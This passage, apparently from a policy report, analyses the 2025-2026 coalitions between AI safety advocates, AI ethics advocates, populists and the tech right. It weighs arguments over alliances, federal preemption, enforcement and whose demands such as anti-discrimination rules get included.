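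The reply to Leicht is that the safety camp has too few supporters to be so selective about its allies. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, describes a protest that March outside Anthropic's office against the AI race. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with the left, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with "constituencies who can lend their power together". He said Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains.

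McCoy thinks the problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are all "symptoms" of the concentration of power in a few unaccountable companies. This is close to the shared-adversary argument of 2023 and has the same difficulty, since other organisations also cause harm, such as a welfare agency with bad software. McCoy's own example also turned out badly, because Humans First became a conservative organisation in the same month that Transformer published the article.

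Leicht and McCoy are partly talking about different things. If a movement of a million people gives a twentieth of its attention to losing control of AI, that equals the full attention of 50,000 people, far more than the March protesters could give. Leicht could accept this and still argue that the attention would go to the wrong policies, such as a moratorium on data centres that does nothing about models already trained. So the disagreement is about whether experts can still write the demands once other people make up most of the movement. The September letter suggests that they sometimes can, at least when only 20 organisations have to agree on the text. The midterm campaigns, in which Democrats won by opposing data centres, are a better example of what Leicht fears.

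Leicht is open to alliances. He favors narrow groups with their own constituencies, and his model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against sexual images of children. He suggests similar groups for workers and artists. In this report's terms, he prefers issue alliances and parallel action to a standing coalition.

### A bargain with the technology right

In late 2025 Leicht also recommended a very different partner, the investors and officials on the "tech right" who had shaped Trump's AI policy. He proposed that safety advocates accept some form of federal preemption in return for the administration's support for rules on frontier safety. His main reason was that if the tech right lost its influence, right-wing populists who understood the technology less well would probably replace it, and he expected them to obstruct useful AI and do little good on safety.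 While both factions remained in the Republican Party, each would hold the other back, leaving outsiders some room to influence policy.

One of Leicht's observations supports McCoy's position more than his own. He asked why David Sacks, then the White House's leading voice on AI, attacked safety advocates more than people worried about jobs, who are often more hostile to technology. One reason, he thought, was that attacking safety advocates carried little political risk. No Republican senator is an effective altruist, but plenty speak for worried parents and workers, so insulting those groups would start a fight inside the party. If that is right, an alliance with unions, churches and parents would make safety advocates riskier to attack.

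For the ethics camp, the bargain could be a disaster, because broad preemption would remove state laws on discrimination in exchange for rules about something else. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was milder because it left states free to regulate deployers. The tech right also turned out not to need a deal, since Trump moved against state laws by executive order in December 2025 without any binding safety rules in return. Now that Democrats have won both chambers, the tech right has less to offer in Congress, though Trump can still veto bills.

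### What the ethics camp fears

Each camp has accused the other of trying to absorb it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recounts how people who feared extinction first called their field "AI safety", until groups with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, adopted the name. The first group switched to "AI alignment", and the others adopted that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. Landau-Taylor, who is critical of both camps, thinks the newcomers wanted to borrow the first group's intellectual authority. He doesn't consider that people who study biased policing might have their own claim to the word "safety".

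For ethics advocates, the danger seems to be more that others will use their causes to advance a different one. Transformer describes present harms as a possible "gateway" for getting existential risk onto the agenda. John Sherman, who leads the AI Risk Network, told the magazine that advocates must take "side roads to get to the destination". The article's examples of people already suffering because of AI include women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who watch traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. An advocate for those moderators could fairly ask what happens to them once existential risk is on the agenda. McCoy gave a stronger reason to put the people worst affected at the centre, which is that they will fight hardest.

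Many civil rights supporters would also not forgive an organisation for sharing a platform with Bannon, let alone with an organiser of the January 6 rally. Spitfire News, reporting on the Manhattan town hall, raised a more practical worry about the laws the allies would support. Nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked whether they were concerned about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill requiring a parent's consent before children could open accounts with companion chatbots. To comply, companies would probably have to check every user's age, perhaps by collecting government identity documents, which hackers have already stolen from other services. Allen dismissed the objection.

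Spitfire News also asks who would enforce the laws that such an alliance wins. Democrats may supply the votes, but the Trump administration would enforce any federal law, including any AI law the new Congress passes in 2027, and Governor Ron DeSantis would enforce Florida's. The concern is strongest for laws that give officials a lot of discretion, such as rules about what children may see. It is much weaker for a right to sue, which victims and courts can use whoever is in power. For an ethics group with unwelcome allies, liability is therefore a safer joint demand than a powerful new regulator.

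### Whose coalition is it?

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". None of the four belongs to either camp that the essayists of 2023 and 2024 wanted to reconcile. The alliances of 2026 are mainly a populist front of unions, churches, parents and conservatives, which a safety organisation did most to assemble. Ethics advocates take part as individuals or through a few smaller groups, and the leading ethics research institutes are absent.

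This may hardly matter for a bill on frontier models. The research on lobbying coalitions found that variety in general helps, and teachers and evangelicals add more variety than two kinds of AI expert would. They also have members in every state. But the essayists expected each camp to bring its own demands, and the ethics camp has done poorly at getting its demands included. The declaration includes the camp's concerns about liability, personal data and corporate power, but neither the declaration nor the September letter mentions discrimination.

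Public Citizen and Demand Progress come closest to linking the two camps. Both campaigned against the ban on state laws in 2025, when Public Citizen also signed the civil rights groups' letter. In September 2026, Public Citizen and the lobbying arm of Demand Progress signed the letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute. They are well placed to bring a demand about biased hiring tools from one alliance to the other, but nothing in the September letter suggests that anyone had yet asked them to.
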